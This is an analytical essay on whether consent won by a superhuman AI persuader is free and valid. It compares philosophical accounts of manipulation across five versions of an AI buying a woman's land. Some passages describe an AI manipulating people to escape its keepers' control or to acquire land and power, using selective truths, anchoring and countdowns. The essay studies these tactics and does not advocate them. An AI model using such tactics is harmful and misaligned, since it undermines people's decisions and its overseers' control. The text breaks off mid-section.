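# Manipulation, Legitimate Persuasion and Free Consent in Bargaining with Superhuman Persuaders

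## The question and the terms it needs

A superhuman persuader is a system that changes people's beliefs or choices more effectively than the best human persuaders can. The idea comes from writing about advanced artificial intelligence, where it has mostly stood for a danger, such as a system that persuades its operators to let it past their controls or a government to give up something it should have kept. In a less dramatic case, a system that sought land, money or authority over public decisions could bargain by offering terms, arguing well for them and waiting for people to accept. It would not have robbed anyone, but whether it had wronged them would depend on how it got them to accept.

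Agreement carries this weight because it can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. An owner's agreement turns what would be theft into a sale, and a patient's agreement turns what would be an assault into an operation. A man who takes a field at gunpoint and leaves the market price gets the same field for the same price as a man who buys it, but only the buyer has the owner's agreement. Suppose that an AI far more capable than humans came to hold a large share of the world's land or authority over some decades, and that somebody signed at every step. People who defended the result would point to the signatures, and those who objected would have to explain why these signatures lacked their usual moral force.

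In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom came close to this question when he imagined a power with an overwhelming technological lead. Without making any threat, it gets other countries to lay down their arms by persuading most of their people through an extremely well designed advertising campaign for global unity. Bostrom found it unclear that anyone would have a cogent moral objection to the campaigners turning a temporary lead into permanent rule if they meant to benefit everyone, for instance by setting up a fair and representative world government. Requiring good intentions addresses the worry about where the campaign leads, but leaves open whether the people who laid down their arms decided for themselves.

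### Where the idea of superhuman persuasion comes from

The same book lists social manipulation among six capacities that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, along with improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom used "social manipulation" to mean skill in rhetoric and in modelling people's psychology. An AI could use it to recruit human helpers, to get its keepers to release it from an isolated computer, or to persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary from 2014, explains that Bostrom counted such a capacity as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must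 bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the machine's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Applied to persuasion, Davis's objection suggests that a system could understand a person far better than any human does and still be unable to influence her much.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In Bostrom's takeover scenario, by contrast, the AI that excels at persuasion also surpasses people at nearly everything else. If Altman is right, people will have to bargain with an AI that is more persuasive than they are while they still match or surpass it at other things.

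The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that 2025 had proved him right. By then Altman had turned to a different worry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince everyone of something without intending to. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

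Both men were giving impressions, but experiments now provide firmer evidence. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described AI-generated content as able to match human-written content at persuasion in experimental settings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 8.2 percentage points more than laypeople did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. Coached debaters matched the AI when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

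### Rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving reasons and evidence that they can weigh for themselves. A surveyor who hands over her measurements and explains them is persuading rationally, even if she hopes for a particular decision.

Coercion means getting agreement by force, or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who set a similar threshold. They say coercion involves incentives so strong that it is unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist them.

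Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider objectionable. In the encyclopedia's opening example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and his reasons have failed to convince her. He might now exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, heighten a fear she already has, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Tonya can refuse in every one of these cases, but Irving has given up trying to show her good reasons.

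Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, draws the contrast with coercion that is most useful for bargaining. He says that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A robber makes the consequences of refusing worse, while a manipulative buyer leaves them unchanged and influences how the seller decides. Checking whether the seller had a real alternative is therefore a good way to catch coercion, but it will miss manipulation.

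The phrase "usually think objectionable" narrows the definition. It excludes forms of influence that are neither argument nor threat but that people rarely object to, such as dressing well for an interview or putting a graphic picture on a warning about smoking. If manipulation covered everything outside rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, giving reasons would be the only decent way to influence anyone, which few people would accept. Philosophers disagree about what else the definition needs. Some emphasize the bypassing of reason (producing a choice without engaging the person's capacity to weigh reasons), others trickery, and others pressure.

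Truthfulness does not settle the matter either. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording says nothing false. The encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about influence that works only by giving information, since whoever supplies the facts also selects them, and the selection can steer the listener's choice. This doubt matters a great deal in any bargain where one side knows much more than the other and can predict which facts will sway the other side.

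### Valid consent and free consent

Consent is valid when it changes what the other party is morally permitted to do. It is free when it expresses the person's own judgement rather than someone else's control of that judgement.

Free consent and valid consent coincide in the most obvious cases. A person with a gun to her head gives neither. But one can occur without the other. A ten-year-old who cheerfully agrees to swap the family car for a bicycle is expressing his own judgement, but his agreement gives nobody a right to the car. A customer whom a salesman has worn down over an afternoon may be exercising very little judgement when he signs, yet many people would still hold him to the contract. People therefore dispute whether consent must be free to be valid. If so, a persuader that controlled people's judgement could never acquire anything legitimately by doing so. Otherwise, some of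 its purchases might stand even though the sellers had little control over their own judgement when they agreed.

Manipulation is commonly thought to undermine the validity of consent. Medical ethicists widely hold this view, and their conditions for informed consent often require that nobody has manipulated the patient. They agree far less about which forms of influence count as manipulation, so the principle alone leaves many cases undecided.

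"Manipulation" has a much stronger meaning in the literature on free will. Philosophers there use it for the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, by brainwashing, direct interference with the brain or some supernatural means, and they typically think that it takes away the victim's free will. The encyclopedia calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from everyday manipulation such as guilt trips. It also raises the question of whether everyday manipulation might undermine free will on a smaller scale, and notes that few people have looked into the connection so far. An extremely good persuader would be hard to classify, because it would use ordinary means such as conversation, argument and attention, but its effects on a person might come closer to those of global manipulation.

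### Three grades of persuader

"Superhuman" can cover persuaders of very different strength, and the moral question changes with the grade.

People have long made binding agreements with others who are more persuasive than most, such as good estate agents.

The name "superhuman persuader" is accurate only for a system that persuades better than every human expert at the same task. In text conversation, current systems have outdone the experts whom researchers have tested. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople or negotiators, the most relevant experts for a bargain over land, and they say that such people may do better.

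A practically irresistible persuader gets almost anyone to agree to what it wants, almost every time. Nobody has observed one, but such persuaders appear in thought experiments and forecasts.

A system can be more persuasive than every human expert without being irresistible. The first is a comparison with other persuaders, while the second means that the person being persuaded will not in practice refuse. Suppose the best human seller closes ten deals in a hundred and a machine closes twenty. Four in five people still refuse the machine. Even Bostrom's standard, a capacity beyond that of the rest of civilisation combined, is a comparison of this kind and does not guarantee success with any particular person.

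The LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could gain a great deal of power by being only modestly more persuasive than humans. Dictators have taken over states with human abilities alone, so an AI could back several human proxies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The post also reports a friend's opposing view that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and that societies push back. One commenter adds that evolution has made humans good at persuading one another, so machines should surpass them at persuasion later than at mathematics. Results from text conversations weaken the commenter's guess. The argument about pushback is harder to assess because it concerns how whole societies react over years, while the experiments measure single conversations.

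If the post is right, a system might acquire an enormous amount from people who could each have said no. It would then be false to say of any single sale that the seller had no real power to refuse, so anyone who objected to the outcome would need another reason, such as the methods the system used.

### One sale in five versions

A woman has thought calmly about selling her plot of land and would not accept less than 100,000. That figure is her reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still prefer a deal to no deal. An AI buyer approaches her, and she signs a contract to sell for 70,000.

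In ordinary haggling, the two sides settle somewhere between the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay, and skill decides who gets more of the gap. Here the price is 30,000 below anything the owner would have accepted beforehand, so the buyer's persuasion has done more than win a larger share of that gap. Either the plot is now worth less to her, or she has agreed to sell it for less than it is worth to her. In every version, the buyer makes no threats and tells her nothing false about the plot, and she is free to keep it. The versions differ in what the buyer does to get her to sign.

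- (A) The buyer shows her a true flood survey that she had not seen. Her figure of 100,000 took no account of what the survey contains.

- (B) The buyer shows her only the true facts that favour selling. Every item would survive a fact-check. If a planned road is likely to raise the value of the plot, she does not hear of it from the buyer.

- (C) The buyer opens with an absurdly low offer, then improves it and runs a countdown. She learns nothing new about the plot. The opening figure may drag down her sense of a fair price, which would be a cognitive bias (a systematic departure from sound judgement), and the countdown shortens the time she has to notice. A month later she might well name 100,000 again.

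- (D) The buyer befriends her. They talk for months, and by the end she no longer wants the plot. Her information about the land is what it always was; her wishes have changed. A month after the sale she has no regrets and thinks 70,000 was generous.

- (E) The buyer gives her a sound argument for selling at 70,000, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. She can neither check it nor resist it. An adviser with enough time and ability would confirm every step, but she has no such adviser, and from where she sits a flawed argument of equal polish might look exactly the same.

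A capable human buyer could attempt any of the first four versions and would often fail, but in this case each attempt works by stipulation. Version E also requires a persuader that is irresistible, at least to this owner on this question.

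## What makes an influence manipulative: the philosophers' accounts

All five versions of the sale end with the same signed contract, so any complaint against the buyer has to be about how it influenced the owner. Philosophers have proposed many features that might make an influence manipulative. They test each proposal by looking for clear cases of manipulation that lack the feature, or for influences that have it but clearly aren't manipulative.

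The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes an influence manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers make wrongness part of the definition. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find out where she has hidden a bomb seems to be manipulating her, but he also seems justified. So if we showed that the buyer manipulated the owner, we would have a complaint against the buyer, but something else might outweigh it. We would also still have to decide whether the owner's signature still counts.

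### Bypassing reason

The simplest proposal is that manipulation produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The example that fits best is the subliminal advertisement of popular legend, which shows people a message they never consciously see and so makes them want a drink. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, borrows another case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which the person's reasoning also plays no part. A dean wants Beth, an academic in his department, to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into being industrious and erase whatever values were holding her back.

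If only such cases counted, there would be very little manipulation. Subliminal advertising and hypnosis almost certainly work far less well than people imagine, and none of the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya shuts out her deliberation completely. In Gorin's counterexample, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives quotes Scripture in public, though he is very sceptical that God exists. The voters infer that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. His plan depends on this inference and would fail with people who could not reason, yet it seems clear that he has manipulated them.

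Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more plausible version in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects and other cognitive biases well, since they operate largely outside awareness. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten a person's control over her own life, since she cannot examine an influence she does not know about.

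Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this view, because the target almost always notices them. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father wants her to save the money, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Janice may understand exactly what her father is doing and still cancel out of guilt. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intention obvious.

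This disagreement would affect how to regulate an AI buyer. If manipulation had to be hidden, a notice explaining each tactic in advance would prevent it. Janice's case suggests that a person could read the notice, understand it and give in anyway.

A third proposal is that an influence can work through the target's deliberation and still be manipulative, if it brings something non-rational into that deliberation. This fits Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions, and it covers Janice, whose guilt gives her no new information about Brazil. But it also covers many influences that nobody minds. A person who appeals to the Golden Rule asks his listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and much of the appeal's force comes from feeling. Someone who flirts while asking for a date is not appealing to the other person's understanding either.

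Two of Barnhill's cases illustrate the problem. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring in passers-by. The smell works in the same non-rational way on both groups, but Barnhill calls only the homeowner manipulative. A defender of the proposal could count fitting emotions and appetites as part of reason, so that the baker's customers are responding rationally to the prospect of a cookie. But the defender would then have to say which ones are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

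In more recent accounts, manipulation impairs a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Jason Hanna describes at least some types of manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

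One of Gorin's cases fits these definitions well. Ms. Jackson is ninety and wants any treatment that might extend her life. Her doctor thinks an expensive treatment would be futile and does not intend to provide it, but he would rather not tell her so. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. The wording does not frighten her so much that she cannot think, but it does sway her. Given how much she values medical treatment, she would otherwise have insisted on it.

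The main difficulty with these accounts is deciding which reasons count. Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Judged by his own beliefs and values, Jacques has reasoned well, and James has not interfered with his reasoning. To fault James on these accounts, we have to say that Jacques had good reason to live whatever he believed.

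Even that wider standard fails in the case of Candidate Green. Green cares only about global warming and knows she cannot win an election on it. Polling experts tell her which other policies the voters want, and she argues persuasively for those. Gorin stipulates that these popular policies are also the right ones. Most of her voters oppose her plans for greenhouse gases, which she pursues aggressively once in office. They did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them.

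Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. A manipulator chooses reasons for their power to move the other person, regardless of whether they justify what she then does, and sometimes a good reason moves her best. In a later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls manipulation a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Green's speeches fit this description even though her arguments are good, because she had decided in advance to argue for whatever would win.

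### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulative action by the manipulator's aim. Noggle imagines a person as having three psychological levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to them if and only if they are relevant to her situation. Her desires should agree with what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should be appropriate and should draw her attention to whatever matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of her levers away from its ideal setting.

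The definition brings together lies, temptation, red herrings and sulking, which otherwise seem to have little in common. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he wants Chinese food again, so he sulks. He wants Gretel's sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should on her turn. He isn't trying to inform her, since she already knows what he would like.

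Noggle judges manipulation by the ideals the manipulator himself has in mind for the other person, for two reasons. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, whether or not it is true. It also guarantees that at least one person, the influencer, can tell whether he is acting manipulatively.

On this account, the same method can be innocent or manipulative, depending on which way the influencer means to move someone. If you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are not manipulating me, even though you are appealing to my feelings. The account also implies, less plausibly, that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and points out that we can condemn the man for his racism instead. An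 AI buyer that sincerely believed its countdown helped people decide well would not be manipulating them either.

Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that this leaves out the homeowner's cookies, since a smell is not a reason. Gorin also objects, arguing that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better.

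Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it is too broad. She imagines a vice president who gets a president to approve the torture of prisoners by flattering his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. She also imagines a political adviser who gets the same approval by telling the president that looking tough will win him re-election. She considers only the vice president manipulative, although the adviser may also have led the president to fall short of an ideal by making him too self-interested. She adds the condition that the target must fall short in a way that is typically against her self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. On this view, a buyer who appealed to the owner's greed would usually not be manipulating her, but one who played on her insecurity would be.

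All of these trickery accounts have trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a man who cooks horribly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He need not be trying to give her a false belief, and it is hard to say which of her mental states he wants to make faulty.

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King made pressure central to manipulation by placing it between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their example of a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice, but feels intimidated and agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, but possible. Manipulation can also work without pressure, as when Shakespeare's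 Iago leads Othello to murder by planting suspicions. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure does not explain why we use one word for both. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both lead someone into a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. The encyclopedia leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works this way, and there is some reason to doubt it. A parent who buys a teenager a phone to stop the nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the price. If so, the teenager's pressure worked without leading him into a mistake.

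### Carelessness, and manipulation without intention

Klenk suggests that a manipulator tries to change what someone does, thinks or feels without caring whether his method reveals reasons to her. A method reveals reasons if it helps her recognise her reasons and so do what they support. A picture or a display of emotion may do this just as well as an argument.

Klenk sets two conditions and counts an influence as manipulative if it violates either of them:

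- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.

- The method that the influencer chooses would in fact reveal reasons to her.

A politician who does not care about the environment might win office with good arguments for protecting it, because the voters care. Her arguments reveal reasons, but she uses them because they win votes, and she would have been just as happy with a method that won votes without revealing any. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it also chooses his method because it works, whether or not it reveals reasons. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit the same description, so this account covers open pressure and well-meant nudges as well as trickery.

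On Klenk's account, an influencer can avoid manipulating people without caring about their goals. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care what becomes of its readers, but he isn't manipulating them as long as he wants them to respond to those benefits. Two marketers could therefore put up identical posters and only one be manipulating his readers, because he would have been equally content to persuade them with a jingle.

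Klenk's formal conditions miss a case they are meant to cover. Klenk imagines that the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Every available method would then reveal reasons, so nobody could violate the condition about choosing a different method. Klenk thinks one could still manipulate Spock and adds the other condition to cover this. But a proof reveals reasons to Spock whatever the sender's motive, so a sender who cared nothing about reasons would satisfy both conditions and not count as manipulative. The informal idea, that a manipulator is not ultimately motivated by whether his method reveals reasons, handles the case better.

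Klenk was writing about people, but this approach suits systems without human intentions better than most of its rivals do. Suppose a company trains a system to buy land by reinforcing whatever patterns of conversation end in a signature. After enough training, the system opens with very low offers and runs countdowns. Nobody at the company chose these tactics, and the system may have no view about which beliefs or emotions would be ideal for an owner. Noggle's 1996 account requires someone who has such a view and aims to violate it. Hanna and Renzo also require an intention. On their definitions, the countdown is manipulation if a human buyer uses it knowingly, but perhaps not if a system arrived at it by trial and error, even though the owner's experience is the same.

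Klenk's condition about choosing a different method is easier to apply because we can investigate it without deciding whether the system intends anything. An investigator could set up conversations in which the method that reveals most to the owner differs from the one most likely to get her signature, and record which the system uses. If it always uses the one most likely to get her signature, it meets the description of a careless influencer. Klenk recommends a similar approach for people, and suggests using causal models to work out what a manipulator would have done if the alternatives had been different.

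Applying the account to machines raises further problems. Klenk uses "negligence" as a technical term, so it may apply to a system that cannot care about anything, even if calling such a system careless seems odd. We could also still blame the people who trained the system and did not check it. But the account covers only influence that aims to change a person in some way. Sam Altman worried that a widely used model might convince everyone of something without meaning to. A model that shifted opinions as a by-product of answering questions would not be choosing a method of influence, so the account's conditions would not apply.

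The definition is also very broad. Parents who just want a small child to do something often do not explain their reasons, and Klenk accepts that they are manipulating the child. Whether manipulation is wrong then depends on whether the norms of the situation call for persuasion. That makes the definition easier to accept, but it means that much of the argument about a land sale becomes an argument about what buyers and sellers owe each other.

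### Doing without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is associated with many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none is necessary or sufficient by itself.

Shlomo Cohen developed this view at book length in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees manipulation as a cluster concept, unified by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. An influence resembles the clear cases more closely if it gets into the target's head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she does not want, or differs from what people expect in the situation. It also matters whether the influencer intends to operate her in this way. Many of these features come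 in degrees, so no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. Cohen also counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is typically bad.

A scale of this kind is useful for thinking about superhuman persuaders. A more skilled persuader would be better at knowing what is in someone's head and finding her vulnerabilities, so the same friendly sales talk might become more manipulative as the system giving it improved. But Cohen's view gives no firm verdict on cases in the middle of the scale, and a seller who wants to undo a contract needs one.

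Barnhill suggests, more practically, that we identify the specific feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. We could then discuss the five sales without first agreeing on what manipulation is. This approach works best where one feature stands out, as the missing road does in version B.

### Selective truth

The buyer in version B might point out that it could not have told the owner everything, but this does not justify choosing to leave out the planned road. People who favour nudges offer a similar defence when they argue that it isn't manipulative for a doctor to choose deliberately whether to mention the survival rate or the death rate first, because one of them has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers,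 and who takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, looks closely at persuaders who suppress true information. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She thinks that the facts are accurate but that he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

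- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a conclusion.

- She believes that the conclusion is true and that it can be justified.

- She knows of something true that Bob might take as important evidence against it.

- She deliberately keeps this from him because it might mislead him.

- Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even though she gives him reasons for something she herself believes. Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant, so we cannot assume he would consent to what she is doing. She also treats his reasoning as something to work around and weakens his control over any choices he later bases on the belief. He cannot protect himself by pausing to think calmly, because the manipulation has affected what he would be thinking about.

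Breakey does not object to every omission. A speaker who is short of time may stick to the points she finds most important and put them first. This excuse weakens as the conversation goes on, and a system that could talk to the owner for as long as she liked would rarely have it. Mentioning the road in the fine print would not excuse the system either if the purpose was to keep her from noticing it. Noggle makes a related point about flooding someone with irrelevant information so that she cannot concentrate on what is relevant. A machine that produces text at almost no cost could hide the road among many true but irrelevant facts.

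Version B does not fit Breakey's definition neatly, because the definition requires the persuader to believe the conclusion. A buyer who knows that the plot will soon be worth much more may not believe that the owner would be right to sell for 70,000. Breakey warns that an argument can fail one of his conditions and still be morally wrong, and this buyer looks worse than Anna, who was at least trying to lead Bob to the truth.

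The condition about expectations matters more for bargaining. People know that salespeople, and anyone else openly acting as a negotiator or an adversary, present only their own side, so they can look for the missing facts elsewhere or decline to talk. If the AI introduces itself as a buyer and bargains like one, the owner has good reason to expect silence about the road, and Breakey would not call that silence rational manipulation.

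His answer changes when the roles are unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect her to tell you frankly about anything relevant to your purchase, even if she doesn't do that for other customers. The owner would be in much the same position if an AI assistant that had managed her finances for years made an offer for her land.

Noggle makes no exception for open salesmanship. His examples of manipulation include charities that collect for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of the money goes on overheads. For him, an omission is manipulative when the speaker leaves out something he considers relevant in order to mislead the listener. He and Breakey therefore disagree about an open buyer who keeps quiet about the road. Breakey seems to me too quick to excuse this buyer. Knowing that he is hiding something does not tell the owner what it is, and the warning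 does little for her if she has no way of finding out.

A persuader can therefore manipulate someone using only true and relevant facts, by leaving others out. If Gorin and Klenk are right, the persuader's reason for choosing an argument can also make it manipulative. Someone who knew all the facts could discover the missing road by reading a transcript of the sale, but no one could discover Candidate Green's motive by checking her arguments.

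### The five sales

In the table below, the buyer understands how each method works and chooses it only because it expects the owner to sign as a result. The owner knows that the buyer wants to buy her land. In version B, the buyer knows about the road, and in version E, it believes its own argument.

| Account | A: flood survey | B: one-sided facts | C: low offer and countdown | D: friendship | E: argument she cannot check |
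|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Partly | The low offer | Yes, unless she knows its purpose | No |
| Non-rational influence | No | No | Yes | Yes | If its polish moves her |
| Interference with reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Depends which reasons count | If its polish moves her |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she knows its purpose | No |
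| Pressure | No | No | The countdown | If refusing would cost her the friendship | No |
| Induced mistake | No | Yes | Yes | If she misjudges the friendship or acts against her judgement | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster concept | Barely | To some degree | Strongly | Strongly | To some degree |

Only the carelessness account counts version A as manipulation. The survey is true and relevant, and the owner can weigh it, but the buyer would have used anything else that worked equally well. This verdict seems to be a serious objection to the account, since the case is about as clear an example of rational persuasion as bargaining offers. Klenk could reply that manipulation is not always wrong. The verdict is also informative about the buyer, which we should expect to behave differently the next time the facts favour the owner.

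The disagreement over version B is about whether to judge the facts one by one or as a set. Taken one by one, each fact gives the owner a real reason, so there is no non-rational influence. Taken as a set, the facts keep her from responding to her reasons for holding out, and the buyer knows it. The influence is only partly hidden, because she can guess that a buyer is leaving things out but cannot tell what.

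Nearly everyone can object to version C, though to different parts of it. The low opening offer may influence her without her noticing, while the countdown pressures her openly.

Version D is harder. If the owner believes the buyer likes her for her own sake, her affection rests on a false belief that the buyer has encouraged, and Noggle's account covers the case. Now suppose she knows why it befriended her, and her wishes change anyway. Nothing is hidden, and nobody has tricked her. Whether the buyer has interfered with her reasons depends on whether we go by her wishes before they met or her wishes now. Going by her present wishes, she did well to sell. Her lack of regret does not settle the matter, because Beth might also be content with the values her dean's psychologists gave her.

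In version E, the argument is sound and the buyer believes it, so there is no trickery. But if the owner signs only because the argument is polished, its soundness plays no part in her decision. In Renzo's terms, she may be doing what she has reason to do for the wrong reason. Klenk's second complaint, besides the buyer's motive, is that an argument the owner cannot check may not help her recognise her reasons at all. Relying on an expert can be rational, but polish alone is a poor reason to do so. She would be in a better position if she had independent grounds for trusting the buyer, such as a long record of arguments that other people had checked.

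Finally, suppose a buyer uses only good reasons, omits nothing relevant and gives the owner the means to check every step. Most of the accounts then give no grounds for calling the buyer manipulative. Gorin's and Klenk's still do, because they depend on why the buyer chose those reasons, and Cohen could place the buyer somewhere on his scale.

A defender of the trickery account might try to reach the same verdict by saying that such a persuader always hides a relevant fact, its own indifference to whether its arguments are good. Klenk considers a similar reply in the case of voters whose politician does not care about the environment. He objects that it comes close to a vicious circle, because it would define manipulation as trying to make people break a rule against falling for manipulation. The defender can avoid the circle by appealing instead to the ordinary rule that people should attend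 to relevant facts. The politician's indifference is relevant because it affects whether she will keep her promises.

In a land sale, this fact matters much less. The price and the plot are the same whatever the buyer cares about, and an owner who can check the argument herself does not need the buyer to be sincere. In version E she cannot check it, so she has to rely on the buyer to care whether its arguments are sound.

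## Whether consent won by manipulation is valid

An owner who decides that a buyer manipulated her into selling her land will want to know whether she can get it back. The common view that manipulation undermines consent suggests that she can. But people often manipulate each other in small ways, and hardly anyone thinks that a present won by sulking was never really given. Either such cases aren't manipulation, or some manipulated consent is valid.

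### What consent does and what it requires

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow your car. You have a right that he not take the car, and he has a duty not to take it. If you agree, you waive the right and release him from the duty. He might still be wrong to take the car, perhaps because his trip isn't important and your family will be stuck without it. But he no longer wrongs you in the way he would by taking it without your permission.

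Consent also has limits, some of which apply without being stated. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) gives the example of ear piercing. If I ask you to pierce my ears, I permit only you to do it, and I don't permit you to do anything else to my body. I also permit it only with a sterile needle, even if I don't say so.

Renzo thinks we have the power to consent because it is useful to both sides. A patient can arrange an operation, and a parent can buy a pizza, without anyone wronging them. The surgeon and the seller benefit too, because they can do their work with the assurance that they aren't wronging anyone. They would lose much of this assurance if flaws they could not detect often made consent invalid.

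*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) lists five conditions for valid informed consent. The person must be capable of deciding for herself, the other party must disclose certain information, she must understand what she is agreeing to, she must agree voluntarily, and she must indicate that she agrees. The owner of the plot is a competent adult who signed a contract, so if her consent was invalid, the buyer failed to disclose the required information, she did not understand what she was agreeing to, or she did not agree voluntarily.

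Voluntariness is the hardest condition of valid consent to judge. Faden and Beauchamp proposed that a decision is autonomous only if nobody else substantially controls it. They thought some manipulation is controlling enough to invalidate consent, but gave no way of telling which. Mandava and Millum look for one by asking why coercion invalidates consent. A threat to splash someone's shoes would not invalidate consent, because we would expect her to ignore it. A cashier who empties the till for an armed robber isn't to blame, because he had no reasonable alternative. Mandava and Millum conclude that manipulation, too, makes a decision involuntary only if it leaves the person with no reasonable alternative.

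### The bicycle, the flower and the dinner

Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" to mean any influence, short of coercion, that disrespects a person's autonomy by illegitimately interfering with a decision that is hers to make. Their claim that all manipulation disrespects autonomy is therefore true by definition. They also use three cases to argue for a more controversial claim, that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent.

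Bill knows his bicycle is in poor condition but tells Anne it is in perfect shape, and she buys it for a hundred dollars. On her first ride the brakes don't work. Her consent was invalid because Bill did not disclose a fact he had good reason to think relevant, and she did not understand what she was buying.

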